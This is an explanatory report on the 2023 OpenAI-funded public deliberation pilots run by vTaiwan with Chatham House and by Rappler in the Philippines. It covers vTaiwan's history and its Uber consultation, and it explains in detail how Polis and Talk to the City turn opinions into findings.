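# AI-assisted public deliberation on AI governance in Taiwan and the Philippines

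## What did OpenAI ask for, and who answered from Taiwan and the Philippines?

In 2023 two civic organisations in Asia asked members of the public how artificial intelligence should behave, with funding from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In Taiwan a volunteer community called vTaiwan, working with the British think tank Chatham House, had people vote on short statements online and then held an in-person meeting. In the Philippines the news organisation Rappler gathered small groups in a chat room where ChatGPT moderated the discussion. Some sessions also had a human moderator.

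Both pilots were part of Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. vTaiwan and Rappler each had a following in its home country before receiving the grant.

### Why a company would ask the public

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. The company that trains the model also shapes how it responds, including which requests it refuses, when it takes a side, and whose customs it assumes. The law leaves many of these choices open, and one company's choices affect users in many countries.

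One of the questions OpenAI suggested to applicants was whether an AI system's answers about women's rights or LGBTQ rights should change with the user's location. A person could reasonably say no, because these rights apply in every country and a woman in a conservative country needs accurate answers at least as much as anyone else. Another could object that an American company has no authority to set one answer for every society. vTaiwan and its partners put this question to an international youth group. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues reported in *Recursive Public* (2023) that 144 agreed and 106 disagreed that AI tools should reflect local traditions when they answer people in very religious countries.

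OpenAI said in its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (25 May 2023), that it was asking because no "single individual, company, or even country" should dictate such matters. The programme also had a more practical origin, according to a *Time* magazine article cited in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024). The article traced it to conversations between OpenAI and the team behind Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements, add their own, and see themselves grouped by voting pattern. The idea was that public consultation could guide AI, and that AI could take over some of the slow work of consultation, such as moderating groups and summarising what people write.

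In January 2024, a VentureBeat reporter asked whether the effort was more than a publicity stunt by a company under growing scrutiny. Tyna Eloundou, an OpenAI researcher, conceded in the same interview that many people would call the goal a "moonshot", and her colleague Teddy Lee said that the grants helped the company see its own blind spots. OpenAI had already listed "participation washing", or consultation for the sake of appearances, in its call as one of the things that can undermine a democratic process.

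### The terms of the call

OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which a "broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide on an outcome by a transparent method. In footnotes, it left each part of this definition fairly open. Who counts as representative could depend on the question. A question about children might call for teachers and psychologists, and a local one for people from a single region. The decision could come from a majority vote, elected representatives, or a jury drawn by lot.

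Deliberation is discussion in which people hear reasons and other views before they give a judgement, whereas an opinion poll records what they already think. OpenAI's footnote on the term added that, after successful deliberation, participants should end up closer to consensus, with a deeper understanding of why they differ, or both.

The call offered eight sample questions, and applicants could also write their own. Besides the one on rights and culture, the list covered:

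- how far an assistant should adapt itself to a user's tastes
- how it should answer questions about the views of public figures
- when it may give medical, financial or legal advice
- when, if ever, it should offer emotional support
- whether a model that reads images should identify a person's race, gender, emotions or name
- whom an image generator should depict when a user asks only for "a CEO" or "a nurse"
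- which kinds of content developers should limit or refuse

All of these concern model behaviour. OpenAI restricted the grants to that subject because engineers can run a model with and without a recommended rule and compare the results. They cannot do this with a recommendation about, say, who should share in the profits from AI. The company acknowledged that the public might also want to decide on economic effects and the distribution of benefits, but left those topics for later. The rules under discussion had to stay "within the bounds defined by the law", and OpenAI said the effort was meant to complement government regulation, not replace it.

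OpenAI wrote in its call that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", though it hoped the tools would inform decisions more directly later. It also said that the answers mattered less to it than progress in the methods. The lack of binding force is in tension with OpenAI's own definition, under which a democratic process ends when the participants decide something. Participants in the ten pilots could recommend a rule for ChatGPT, but OpenAI had not agreed to adopt it.

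Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI planned to announce the winners by 14 July, which left teams 14 weeks to design a process, recruit participants, run it and write the report. OpenAI also favoured methods that work online and can be scaled up, and accepted that they might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

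Moats and Ganguly, who studied all ten reports and interviewed or wrote to six of the teams, argue that these terms strongly influenced the projects. They found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis that collected statements from a representative sample, had people vote on them, and computed where they agreed. They also identified unstated assumptions in the call and most of the reports, including that participation must scale, that it concerns one general-purpose model, and that it should end in consensus. The vTaiwan pilot fits much of that description, since it ran on Polis and looked for agreement. Rappler's pilot fits less well because it deliberately used small private groups.

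### Selection and shared documentation

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its review of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten. OpenAI says that many more than ten were good enough and that the committee picked for variety. The winning teams had members from 12 countries, with backgrounds including law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning.

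OpenAI asked the teams to document their work in a common format, which came from Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the programme. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) is the transcript of the September Demo Day where he explained it. A process card describes a method in general terms, covering its inputs, outputs and side effects, how to evaluate it, and where it would fit among an organisation's existing decisions. A run report records what happened when a team used the method on one occasion. Ovadya compared the cards to model cards, the technical summaries that developers publish alongside machine-learning models. The teams kept both kinds of document in a shared online hub so that they could borrow components from each other and AI companies could see what they might adopt.

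Ovadya himself pointed out a gap in the format. For a company to adopt a process, someone must know which of its decisions are open to public input and whose agreement each one needs. He said a catalogue of these decision points would be invaluable but still had to be made. So in September, with the pilots well under way, the teams could describe their methods in detail but had no list of the OpenAI decisions their findings might affect.

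### The two teams

In its public code repository, OpenAI (2023) named five people for each team. The Taiwanese and British team included Alex Krasodomski-Jones of Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs; Carl Miller, who directed a research centre at Demos, another British think tank; and Flynn Devine, an independent researcher. Jia-Wei "Peter" Cui came from vTaiwan and from g0v, the Taiwanese civic-technology community around it. The fifth member, Shu Yang Lin, had affiliations that included PDIS, a digital innovation office within Taiwan's government. The AI Objectives Institute, a research body with bases in the United States and Britain, joined as a third organisation and supplied software for sorting arguments by meaning.

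vTaiwan has run public discussions of Taiwanese laws since 2014. In their proposal vTaiwan and Chatham House borrowed the term "recursive public" from the scholar Christopher Kelty, who used it for groups that can speak to those in power because they build working alternatives themselves. The team's own use of "recursive" was more specific: what one deliberation produces should feed the next, and pass back and forth between communities and decision-makers. The name of the pilot, Recursive Public, comes from there.

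vTaiwan supplied the method, but only about a fifth of the participants were in the Taiwanese group. Devine and colleagues list 212 people in Taiwan, 528 in an international group and 327 in an international youth group.

Rappler's team consisted of Gemma Mendoza, Gilian Uy, Don Kevin Hapal, Ogoy San Juan and Maria Ressa, the organisation's chief executive, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Uy and Hapal worked with data. Mendoza leads Rappler's work against disinformation. She spent five years at the Philippine Senate before she became a journalist, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*.

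Rappler, a news organisation, wanted to take part because of social media. In October 2023 it argued that technology platforms had failed to be transparent or to invest in people who understood local conditions, and that this had opened the way to disinformation, voter manipulation and state-sponsored hatred, with the worst effects in the weaker democracies of the Global South. It wanted the experience of those countries to count before rules for AI were settled. When Rappler (2023) launched the chat room, aiDialogue, at a summit in Manila, Ressa asked to "let Filipino voices be heard". The launch was part of a wider campaign, since Ressa had already co-written a ten-point plan to rein in large technology companies. An organiser with such a public position may attract people who share it, which matters when interpreting what the participants said.

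Rappler worded its question in two ways. In its October account, Rappler described the question as how AI systems should behave, which matches OpenAI's scope. Rappler (2023) asked "How should AI be governed?" when it invited readers to two online sessions on 17 October. The second question is much broader because it includes legislation, and Rappler said at the launch that the resulting ideas should help lawmakers as well as OpenAI.

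Although a newsroom ran the pilot, Rappler described no consultation session on AI in journalism in its October account, the invitation, or its January 2024 summary. Journalists did take part. One of them, Angelo (2023), described in *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm* joining a group discussion with the AI moderator about the use and ethics of AI in general. At a Rappler event in the city of Iloilo on 6 October, Ted Aldwin Ong of the local media council called for ethical guidelines suited to local media, Rappler reported, but he was speaking in a panel discussion, not a consultation session. That autumn Rappler also competed in the AI in Journalism Challenge, a separate programme for newsroom tools, which it won in November.

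| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | OpenAI publishes the call |
| 24 June | Applications close |
| July | OpenAI selects ten teams |
| September | Teams present prototypes at the Demo Day; Rappler launches aiDialogue on the 16th |
| 19 October | Rappler has held 15 sessions |
| 20 October | Deadline for public reports |
| November | The Recursive Public report appears; Rappler's last sessions take place |
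| 16 January 2024 | OpenAI publishes its review and announces a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work |

### What an existing institution might supply

Civic embedding means running a consultation through a body that already has a public, a method and ties to decision-makers. The alternative is a standalone online panel, which organisers recruit for a single exercise with no continuing institution behind it. Panels are quick, and a careful recruiter can match one to a country's population by age, sex or region. But some of the ten teams told OpenAI that the people they recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

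Embedding could help in three ways, and a pilot may achieve one without the others. One is by bringing in different participants. vTaiwan's organisers drew on existing networks and contacted interested parties directly, while Rappler took its chat room to its own public events. Neither method produces a representative sample, and a news organisation's events tend to attract its readers.

An institution might also contribute a method it has tried and corrected over years, but people outside the institution can use that method too. The international groups in Recursive Public used a version of vTaiwan's procedure, though most of their members had no connection to Taiwan that would make them part of vTaiwan's public.

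Good recruitment and good discussion do not by themselves oblige decision-makers to act on the results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), which Devine co-authored, proposes a scale called the Democracy Levels for how democratic decisions about AI actually are. Devine and colleagues on the Recursive Public team acknowledged that their own pilot lacked the firm decision-making end point that Taiwan's parliament had traditionally provided for vTaiwan's work. The results went to OpenAI, which was free to ignore them.

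## How does vTaiwan work, and when has government listened to it?

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement of March and April 2014, when protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop the government from fast-tracking a trade agreement with China. They also wanted officials to consult the public before taking controversial decisions, according to Tseng (2022), in *Algorithmic empowerment*, an ethnographic study of vTaiwan and a similar platform in Madrid.

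Some of the organisers belonged to the civic-technology community g0v (pronounced "gov zero"). In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister without portfolio, came to a g0v hackathon, an event where volunteers work on a problem together. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) recounts that she asked the volunteers for a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan in response.

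At a public meeting on AI in September 2023, Jia-Wei Cui, the vTaiwan member on the OpenAI-funded team, described the older way of making law. He said that experts steered the drafting, but scholars who opposed a plan were seldom invited. Companies lobbied, and the minutes were incomplete even when officials published them. His remarks are in vTaiwan's transcript of the meeting, *9/24 逐字稿整理*.

Accounts differ on who ran the new process. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says in its case study *vTaiwan* that the government's digital innovation office, PDIS, ran it. Participedia describes g0v volunteers working with the Science and Technology Law Institute, a government-affiliated body that rewrote proposals in plain language, and says the government paid. Tseng, who observed from inside the government's digital office from January to March 2018, also found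 volunteers working beside contracted government employees. The joint arrangement is better supported, and it means that vTaiwan depended on the state for money and staff in its busiest years.

### From an issue to a draft law

The process has four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Organisers can return to an earlier stage when the discussion calls for it.

Issues usually enter vTaiwan at a Wednesday meetup, where anyone may suggest one. The process continues only if both the government body responsible for the subject and vTaiwan's own facilitators agree to take the issue on, according to Participedia. A ministry can therefore block an issue, which is why some critics doubt that the process is independent.

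The opinion stage lasts about a month. Organisers publish background documents with a glossary and send out questionnaires asking people what they know about the subject and who else should receive the questions. On a web forum, participants put questions to ministries, which have a week to answer. Participants also vote on statements in Polis, which identifies those that win support across opposing groups. *Conversation Networks* (2025) considers discussion as important as the vote, because discussion beforehand produces better and more varied statements, and discussion afterwards turns the widely supported ones into recommendations that an agency could carry out.

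Organisers then hold two in-person meetings to decide whether to collect opinions for another month. If not, they invite experts, officials and the most active stakeholders to a live-streamed consultation. The facilitator meets the government body in advance and opens the session with a summary of the online results. Stakeholders present their positions and take questions, including some typed by people watching from home. Facilitators follow the Focused Conversation Method, in which people share facts, then feelings, then interpretations, before discussing a decision.

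In the last stage, participants and officials work out where there is "rough consensus", meaning broad agreement short of unanimity. *vTaiwan*, a paper by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, several of whom helped build the process, describes rough consensus as its goal. Organisers write up the result as a guideline for an agency or a bill for parliament. The government then either accepts it or explains why it will not.

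That step needs a respondent, the official or organisation expected to answer what the public has said. The Computational Democracy Project says staff of the relevant agencies had to take part, and Participedia says every ministry had to appoint "participation officers" to deal with questions. Neither rule obliged a ministry or the parliament to do what participants recommended. When someone asked the community whether the executive or legislature had any duty to consider vTaiwan's propositions, the reply in notes kept by g0v was "Officially we have no propositions."

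The OpenAI pilot had no respondent. Cui told the September 2023 meeting that vTaiwan's original design included one, and that the team was still exploring whether OpenAI or another AI developer should take on the role. In their grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House had warned that people might have less reason to take part without an outcome mandated by a government.

### Voices in the room

vTaiwan does not try to assemble a miniature of the Taiwanese population. Its claim to legitimacy is that it gets the voices of all the affected parties into the room. On this view, a rule about taxis has standing if taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers, companies and regulators have all argued over it, even if the people involved look nothing like Taiwan as a whole. Tseng found that vTaiwan's civic hackers cared more about hearing a wide range of opinions than about a high participation rate. The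 questionnaires serve this aim, since each person who answers can name others who ought to be there. Organisers also look for people through ministries' contacts, activist circles, a mailing list and paid advertising.

There is a good argument for working this way when writing a regulation. A random sample of a few hundred people might not include a single Uber driver, though drivers know things about the trade that other citizens do not and will have to live with the rule. In 2017 vTaiwan took up the sharing of intimate images without consent, and it used online discussion so that victims could contribute without revealing their identities. Choosing a panel to match the population by age and region would not have ensured that victims were included.

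But somebody has to decide who counts as affected, and organisers tend to find the people their networks already reach. Participedia warns that self-selection probably leaves out poorer and less educated people and members of marginalised groups. The g0v notes partly support this, since most participants had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. The method also can't show how many Taiwanese people hold a given view, because a result such as 80% support for a statement on vTaiwan's Polis page covers only the people who voted there.

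### The Uber case

vTaiwan's reputation rests largely on one consultation. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, arrived in Taiwan in 2013, and officials had to decide whether to allow it and how to keep competition with taxis fair. In 2015 the ministries of transport, economic affairs and finance asked vTaiwan to take up the question, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, led the work.

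The Polis vote ran from 15 July to 15 August 2015. Tseng reports that 1,737 participants cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments, or about 27 votes each. vTaiwan's project page lists more than 4,000 participants. The page does not explain the difference, which may come from counting people who visited without voting.

Polis at first sorted participants into four groups, which Tseng labels taxi, Uber, government and user. Two days later, after 93 more people had joined, it sorted them into two. One group thought Uber was an illegal business that threatened taxi drivers' livelihoods and should register as a transport company, pay local tax and insure its drivers. The other thought Uber offered a better service than taxis and was not bothered by its legal status. There was still support across the groups for the statement that both Uber and taxi drivers should be able to work for different taxi companies.

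Tang took the points of agreement into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. Uber accepted the outcome, and the administration promised to turn all of the consensus items into regulation, according to vTaiwan's project page. The government of President Tsai Ing-wen, which took office in 2016, then adopted most of the recommendations, as Hung (2020) reported in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*:

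- Taxis no longer had to be yellow.
- The standard taxi fare applied to all passengers.
- Taxis that operated through an app could pick up only passengers assigned by the app.

In this case, the government acted on the public's input. Three ministries asked a question, the public's answer informed negotiations, and the rules changed. Moats and Tseng agree in *Sorting a Public?*, a later study of the same data, that the consultation led the transport ministry to revise several clauses.

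Tseng is more critical of what happened between the vote and the law. In an interview, a contract worker who prepared the results for the face-to-face meeting described leaving out the opinions of minority groups. A second moderator said they dropped only comments that nearly everyone had rejected. The moderators showed stakeholders a list of points with broad support and called it consensus. The list could therefore omit what one camp of voters most wanted, though a stakeholder at the meeting might still raise it.

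The ministry then made its own selection, and in 2017 it summed up its position as requiring Uber to "pay tax, take insurance, take control". Two of those demands closely match the anti-Uber group's statements. Tseng argues that the ministry played down the conflicting views revealed by the vote, and links this to the street protests by Uber drivers and taxi drivers in 2018 and 2019. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because almost any settlement would have cost one side income and might have led its drivers to protest.

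When Moats and Tseng read the comments in the order people posted them, they found more nuanced positions than "for Uber" and "against Uber", and some potential for dialogue between them. Participants may have been more willing to compromise than the two final groups suggested.

### How many issues, and what came of them

vTaiwan's project page supplies the figures that most people quote. By the end of February 2018, it says, 26 cases had gone through the process and 80% of them had led to "some decisive government action". That would be about 21 cases. The phrase is loose enough to cover a new statute, a ministry guideline or an official decision of some other kind.

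Later writers made the claim stronger, turning a count of cases discussed into a count of laws. Participedia counts thirty issues and says the government "executed" over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* reports 28 issues, with 80% leading to legislative action. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation; Joshua Yang is a vTaiwan contributor.

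In January 2020, interviewers told Tang that they regularly cited "26 pieces of legislation" and asked whether this had changed (SayIt transcript, *Interview with Dane Gambrell*, 2020). Tang replied that the number was the same, but that a few had moved from draft to passed by parliament. Some of the 26 were therefore still drafts when people were already citing them as legislation.

The often-repeated figure of 200,000 participants has a similar weakness. Participedia gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020 and notes that not everyone on the list takes part. Individual Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people. Even if each of the 26 cases had drawn 2,300 different people, the total would have been about 60,000.

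Besides the Uber rules, the clearest result is a law creating a "sandbox" for financial technology, in which firms can run small, supervised experiments that existing law does not cover. vTaiwan says it helped pass the law. Its page also lists the consultation on intimate images as an accomplishment, but the entry describes a survey and an online discussion and mentions no change in the law.

In other cases the process stalled, or never started. vTaiwan took up electric scooters in 2019. By January 2020 the stakeholders had reached agreement, Tang said, but no regulation had followed. Taipei, which has dedicated bike lanes, wanted to class the vehicles as electric bicycles, while places without such lanes leaned towards treating them as scooters. In June 2020 Hung urged the government to use vTaiwan to settle a dispute over electronic identity cards. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin,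 Yang and colleagues, 2023), a slide deck on AI tools by four members, lists 29 topics, but the identity cards are not among them.

Twelve of the topics on that list date from 2015, four from 2016 and seven from 2017, and one has no date. The five later topics are scooters in 2019, open parliament in 2020, the OpenAI pilot in 2023, and two on AI law and guidelines listed under 2024. Almost all of vTaiwan's legal record therefore comes from its first three years, when ministries worked with it and it handled mainly digital and business law.

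### Why the government stepped back

Jason Hsu, a co-creator of vTaiwan who later sat in parliament, said that the platform "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018" and that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government has no duty to adopt its recommendations. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Beth Noveck, who directs research on public participation at the GovLab, quoted him with some regret. She had celebrated vTaiwan as a model, but wrote that she had long feared its early success would not last.

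Hsu's explanation is incomplete, because ministries acted on vTaiwan's results in 2015, when it had no binding power either. The later difference was that the government had its own platform, Join. Launched in 2015, Join lets citizens start petitions on national policy, and the participation officers in each ministry help maintain it. Tang called vTaiwan a "prototype" and said that the government had institutionalised parts of it as Join. Join reaches far more people than vTaiwan, and PDIS counts more than 10 million unique visitors to the site. According to Tseng, official support went to Join, and vTaiwan had few resources left for new projects.

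Both descriptions can be true. Some of vTaiwan's practices survived inside the state, where they reached many more people. But vTaiwan produced the Uber rules by bringing opposing parties together for months to work out a draft, which a petition site does not do by itself.

### The November 2024 meeting

The community has openly discussed how to keep organising dialogue, and keep up its energy, after the government's exit. vTaiwan (2024), its record of a meetup on 12 November that year, begins with this question. Members had voted to discuss whether central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking and, if so, which policies suit it, and whether officials should decide when to hold one or a large enough petition should trigger it.

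Before the meeting, 56 people took part in a Polis discussion and cast 1,080 votes on 54 statements, more than thirty of which participants had written. The software placed 41 of the participants in two groups. The larger group, with 35 people, generally agreed that a formal system would serve open government. The six people in the other group all thought that any topic was suitable for deliberation, and they were unsure about a formal system or opposed to it. The organisers interpreted this as a worry that official procedure would make deliberation less free. The group is too small to show how common this objection is, even among supporters of vTaiwan.

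The two groups agreed that officials should publish results and follow them up, that organisers should check who had not taken part, and that the number of participants is a poor measure of success. They also accepted that online tools do not solve the problem that some people, particularly older people, struggle to get online.

About twenty people came in person. A veteran facilitator known as Da-ming told them that power struggles between politicians at different levels of government can block a deliberation or its results, and that officials may set aside even a strong consensus if it conflicts with their plans. His examples included a resort development in Taitung and participatory budgeting in the city of Taichung, though neither was a vTaiwan case. He added that good deliberation needs representative participants and a reliable procedure, which both cost money, while governments prefer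 cheap forms of consultation.

Participants then discussed a legal duty to deliberate, with penalties for agencies that failed to do so. They thought this possible in theory but likely to cause more controversy in practice, and they saw little incentive for a government to introduce it. Some still wanted a law, provided that it included a way to revise the procedure before it became a fixed routine. Others replied that an agency could follow every required step and ignore the result, leaving civil servants and citizens with extra work for nothing. One proposal was to require the heads of ministries to attend, host a table and then commit to the outcome or respond to it. That would restore the respondent's role and give it to someone with authority.

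They did agree that a deliberation procedure without proper support and follow-through harms both junior officials and participants. They also agreed that deliberation has uses besides changing policy, such as helping the public understand an issue, and that local groups or elected representatives could start with small events.

vTaiwan has since continued as a civic group without a guaranteed audience in government. In December 2024 it held a roundtable with the Taiwan Network Information Center to gather views for a proposed basic law on AI, Yang and Bachmann report. In 2025 the participation network People Powered described it as "fully volunteer-driven, without direct government support", in a passage reproduced in the Japanese note *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025). Its fame has held up better than its access to ministries. In August 2026 *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study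 of 119 Polis conversations, still ranked vTaiwan as perhaps the most cited use of the tool in popular writing. The example it gave was the Uber consultation, which it dated to 2018, three years too late.

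## How do Polis and language models turn opinions into findings?

The Recursive Public team used two tools to analyse participants' statements. Polis, which vTaiwan has used since 2015, works only from votes and ignores the wording of the statements. Talk to the City, a newer tool from the AI Objectives Institute, uses language models to sort statements by meaning. Each tool reduces hundreds of opinions to a short list of findings, and the choices of the people who build and run it can change that list.

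### From votes to groups

Organisers start a Polis conversation by writing a question and some seed statements, which give the first visitors something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time, choose agree, disagree or pass, and cannot reply to each other. The developers say they left out reply threads to make it harder for individuals to drag a discussion off topic (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Participants can add statements, but organisers can reject them. In the Uber consultation, organisers removed about half of the nearly 200 statements for being unclear, irrelevant or repetitive.

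*It Takes Three to Converse*, the 2026 study of 119 conversations, found that where organisers let in a steady flow of new statements, the median participant answered only 15% of those available. Polis therefore has to select statements for each person. It draws them at random, with higher odds for those that are new, that separate participants from each other, or that have attracted agreement and few passes. This weighting strongly favours popular statements. After ten votes each, and with everything else equal, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with. An unpopular idea may collect few votes after a bad start. The weighting was part of Polis when the Recursive Public pilot ran in 2023, but it did not exist in 2015, and a bug disabled it between March 2025 and July 2026.

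Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If eight people agreed and two disagreed, everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.6. Polis generally drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements. In the Uber case, that left 1,238 of almost 2,000 participants.

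With 100 statements, each row is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to draw. Polis reduces them to two using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which people's votes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the Uber data, the first direction separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second, which mostly concerned regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The two-dimensional map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation.

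Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so people who voted on few statements would otherwise bunch in the middle of this map. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is therefore placed twice as far out. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

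The last step is k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the others. Since the search starts at two, Polis will normally divide even a crowd that largely agrees.

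Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to all of these steps. Filling gaps with averages attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and principal component analysis is not a method for yes-or-no data. K-means minimises the total distance between people and their group's centre, so someone with unusual views can land in a group whose centre is far away. Grossi argues from the mathematics and does not measure how often the results mislead anyone. There is some evidence from a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited in *It Takes Three to Converse*, in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

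The groups are also hard to check. Each time new votes arrive, Polis starts its calculation from the previous result. This is fast, but it makes the final groups depend on earlier stages of the conversation, which are not included in the data that organisers can download. When *It Takes Three to Converse* recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the published number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Neither number is necessarily right, so organisers should treat a statement such as "participants split into two camps" as a description of one reasonable grouping among several.

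### Agreement across groups

Once it has groups, Polis can look for statements that all of them support. Small and colleagues call their measure group-aware consensus, while Yang and Bachmann call it "group informed consensus", the name more common today. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate closer to 1/2 when there are few votes. A group that has not voted gets 1/2, and a single agree vote raises this to 2/3 rather than 100%.

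Suppose that 100 people form two groups, one of 80 and one of 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in the group of 80 | Agrees in the group of 20 | Overall support | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 (77/82 = 0.94) | 6 (7/22 = 0.32) | 82% | 0.30 |
| Statement B | 60 (61/82 = 0.74) | 15 (16/22 = 0.73) | 75% | 0.54 |

Statement A has more supporters overall, but most of the smaller group does not support it. About three quarters of each group supports Statement B. The score is roughly the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree with a statement. That chance is about 30% for A and 54% for B.

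Polis would still show statement A to organisers, but as a view typical of the larger group. A second measure divides one group's estimated probability of agreeing by the estimate for everyone outside it. For A this gives 0.94 / 0.32, so members of the larger group are about three times as likely to agree as other participants.

Small and colleagues chose multiplication to protect minorities from a "tyranny of the majority". A majoritarian could reply that 20 people should not be able to push down a statement that 82 out of 100 support, especially when those 20 just happened to take part. This objection becomes more serious as the group gets smaller. In the Polis discussion before vTaiwan's November 2024 meeting, one group had 35 people and the other had six. If all of them voted on a statement, one person switching from disagree to agree would raise their group's estimate by 0.125 in the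 small group but by less than 0.03 in the large one.

The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. If Polis split the group of 80 into two groups of 40 with identical opinions, statement B's score would fall from 0.54 to 0.40 without anyone changing a vote. The score is therefore useful for ranking statements within one conversation, but it can't show that one public is more united than another.

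The wording of statements affects the findings as much as the arithmetic does. In the Uber consultation, opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A vague or tactful version of a contested idea can win agreement across groups because it leaves out the part they disagree about.

Devine and colleagues used a simpler standard for their headline results in the Recursive Public report, counting all voters together. They called a statement "firm consensus" if at least 70% agreed and "super-consensual" if at least 90% did. By this standard, statements A and B are both firm consensus, and A looks stronger. The team had reason to look beyond the Polis groups because people did not separate into very distinct camps in its opening discussion, which asked broadly about priorities for AI governance. Overall percentages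 lose little information in that situation. They lose more on a divisive question, such as the one the youth group discussed about AI and local culture, because they can't show whether the dissenters all belong to the same group.

A large number of agreed statements is also less impressive than it sounds, because Polis users mostly agree with what they see. In the 119 conversations, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Disagreements made up 29% of the votes on seed statements and 17% of the votes on statements that participants wrote. The high level of agreement is perhaps partly because the software is more likely to show users statements that others liked.

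### How little ten votes prove

The Recursive Public team mapped its opening discussion and highlighted statements with 90% consensus and at least ten votes. A statement could meet that standard with nine agrees out of ten votes. But if those ten voters were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for support in the wider group would run from roughly 60% to 98%.

If 75% of the whole group would agree with a statement, ten random voters would produce nine or more agrees about 24% of the time. Across hundreds of statements, a fair number would look super-consensual by chance. Larger vote counts are far more reliable. One statement in the pilot, on the need to educate people about AI's benefits and limits, had 77 agrees and three disagrees, which gives an interval of about 90% to 99% for agreement in the whole group.

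To appear on the map, a statement needed only six votes, with 75% of voters giving the same answer, whether agree or disagree. This cut the list from 389 statements to 250. But if people were evenly divided on a statement and six of them voted, at least five would choose the same side about 22% of the time, and the statement would wrongly be recorded as a consensus.

These calculations make the pilot's results look more reliable than they are, because its voters were not a random sample. One of the ten votes may also be automatic, since Polis records the author of a statement as agreeing with it. The group formula does not solve the problem, because ten votes spread proportionally over groups of 80 and 20 people would include about two from the smaller group, too few to show what that group thinks. A sensible rule would require a minimum number of votes from each group, or require the interval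 to be reported alongside the percentage.

### Talk to the City

Polis treats a statement as a column of votes. It works equally well in Chinese and English for that reason, but it can't tell that two statements make the same point, and someone has to read hundreds of them to work out what people were talking about. The Recursive Public team gave this job to Talk to the City. As Devine and colleagues describe it, the 2023 version had four steps:

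1. A language model extracts the main arguments from what people wrote and puts them in a similar style.
2. Software converts each argument into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Arguments with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Clustering algorithms group arguments whose embeddings are close together. One of them, UMAP, flattens the embeddings into a map while trying to keep neighbours near each other. Two others, HDBSCAN and spectral clustering, divide the arguments into topics.
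4. A language model writes a label and a summary for each cluster.

Polis groups people who vote alike, while Talk to the City groups similar ideas. The difference is useful when people who disagree on most things share a priority. For example, two voters from opposite Polis groups might both want AI companies to report their energy use, and Talk to the City would put their statements in the same cluster. Talk to the City can also produce as many clusters as the analyst wants, whereas Polis produces at most five groups.

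However, embeddings group ideas by subject, whether or not the same people support them. The pilot's cluster on international governance contained proposals for a world authority over AI, which participants rejected, and for a permanent global forum, which they backed. Only the Polis votes showed this difference in support. According to the institute's page *Talk to the City*, readers can filter the arguments in the resulting report by level of consensus, so the report used both the clusters and the votes.

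The automatic labels were the weakest part of the process. The software suggested "AI and Environmental Sustainability" for one cluster and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" for another. After reading the statements, the team renamed them "Conservationism", covering worries about AI's own energy use and waste, and "Techno-environmentalism", covering hopes that AI could help protect nature. An analyst wrote all the final descriptions by hand, and the team acknowledged that another analyst could legitimately have interpreted the clusters differently. One cluster, on democracy and security, had such a wide gap in the middle that the team thought it was probably two.

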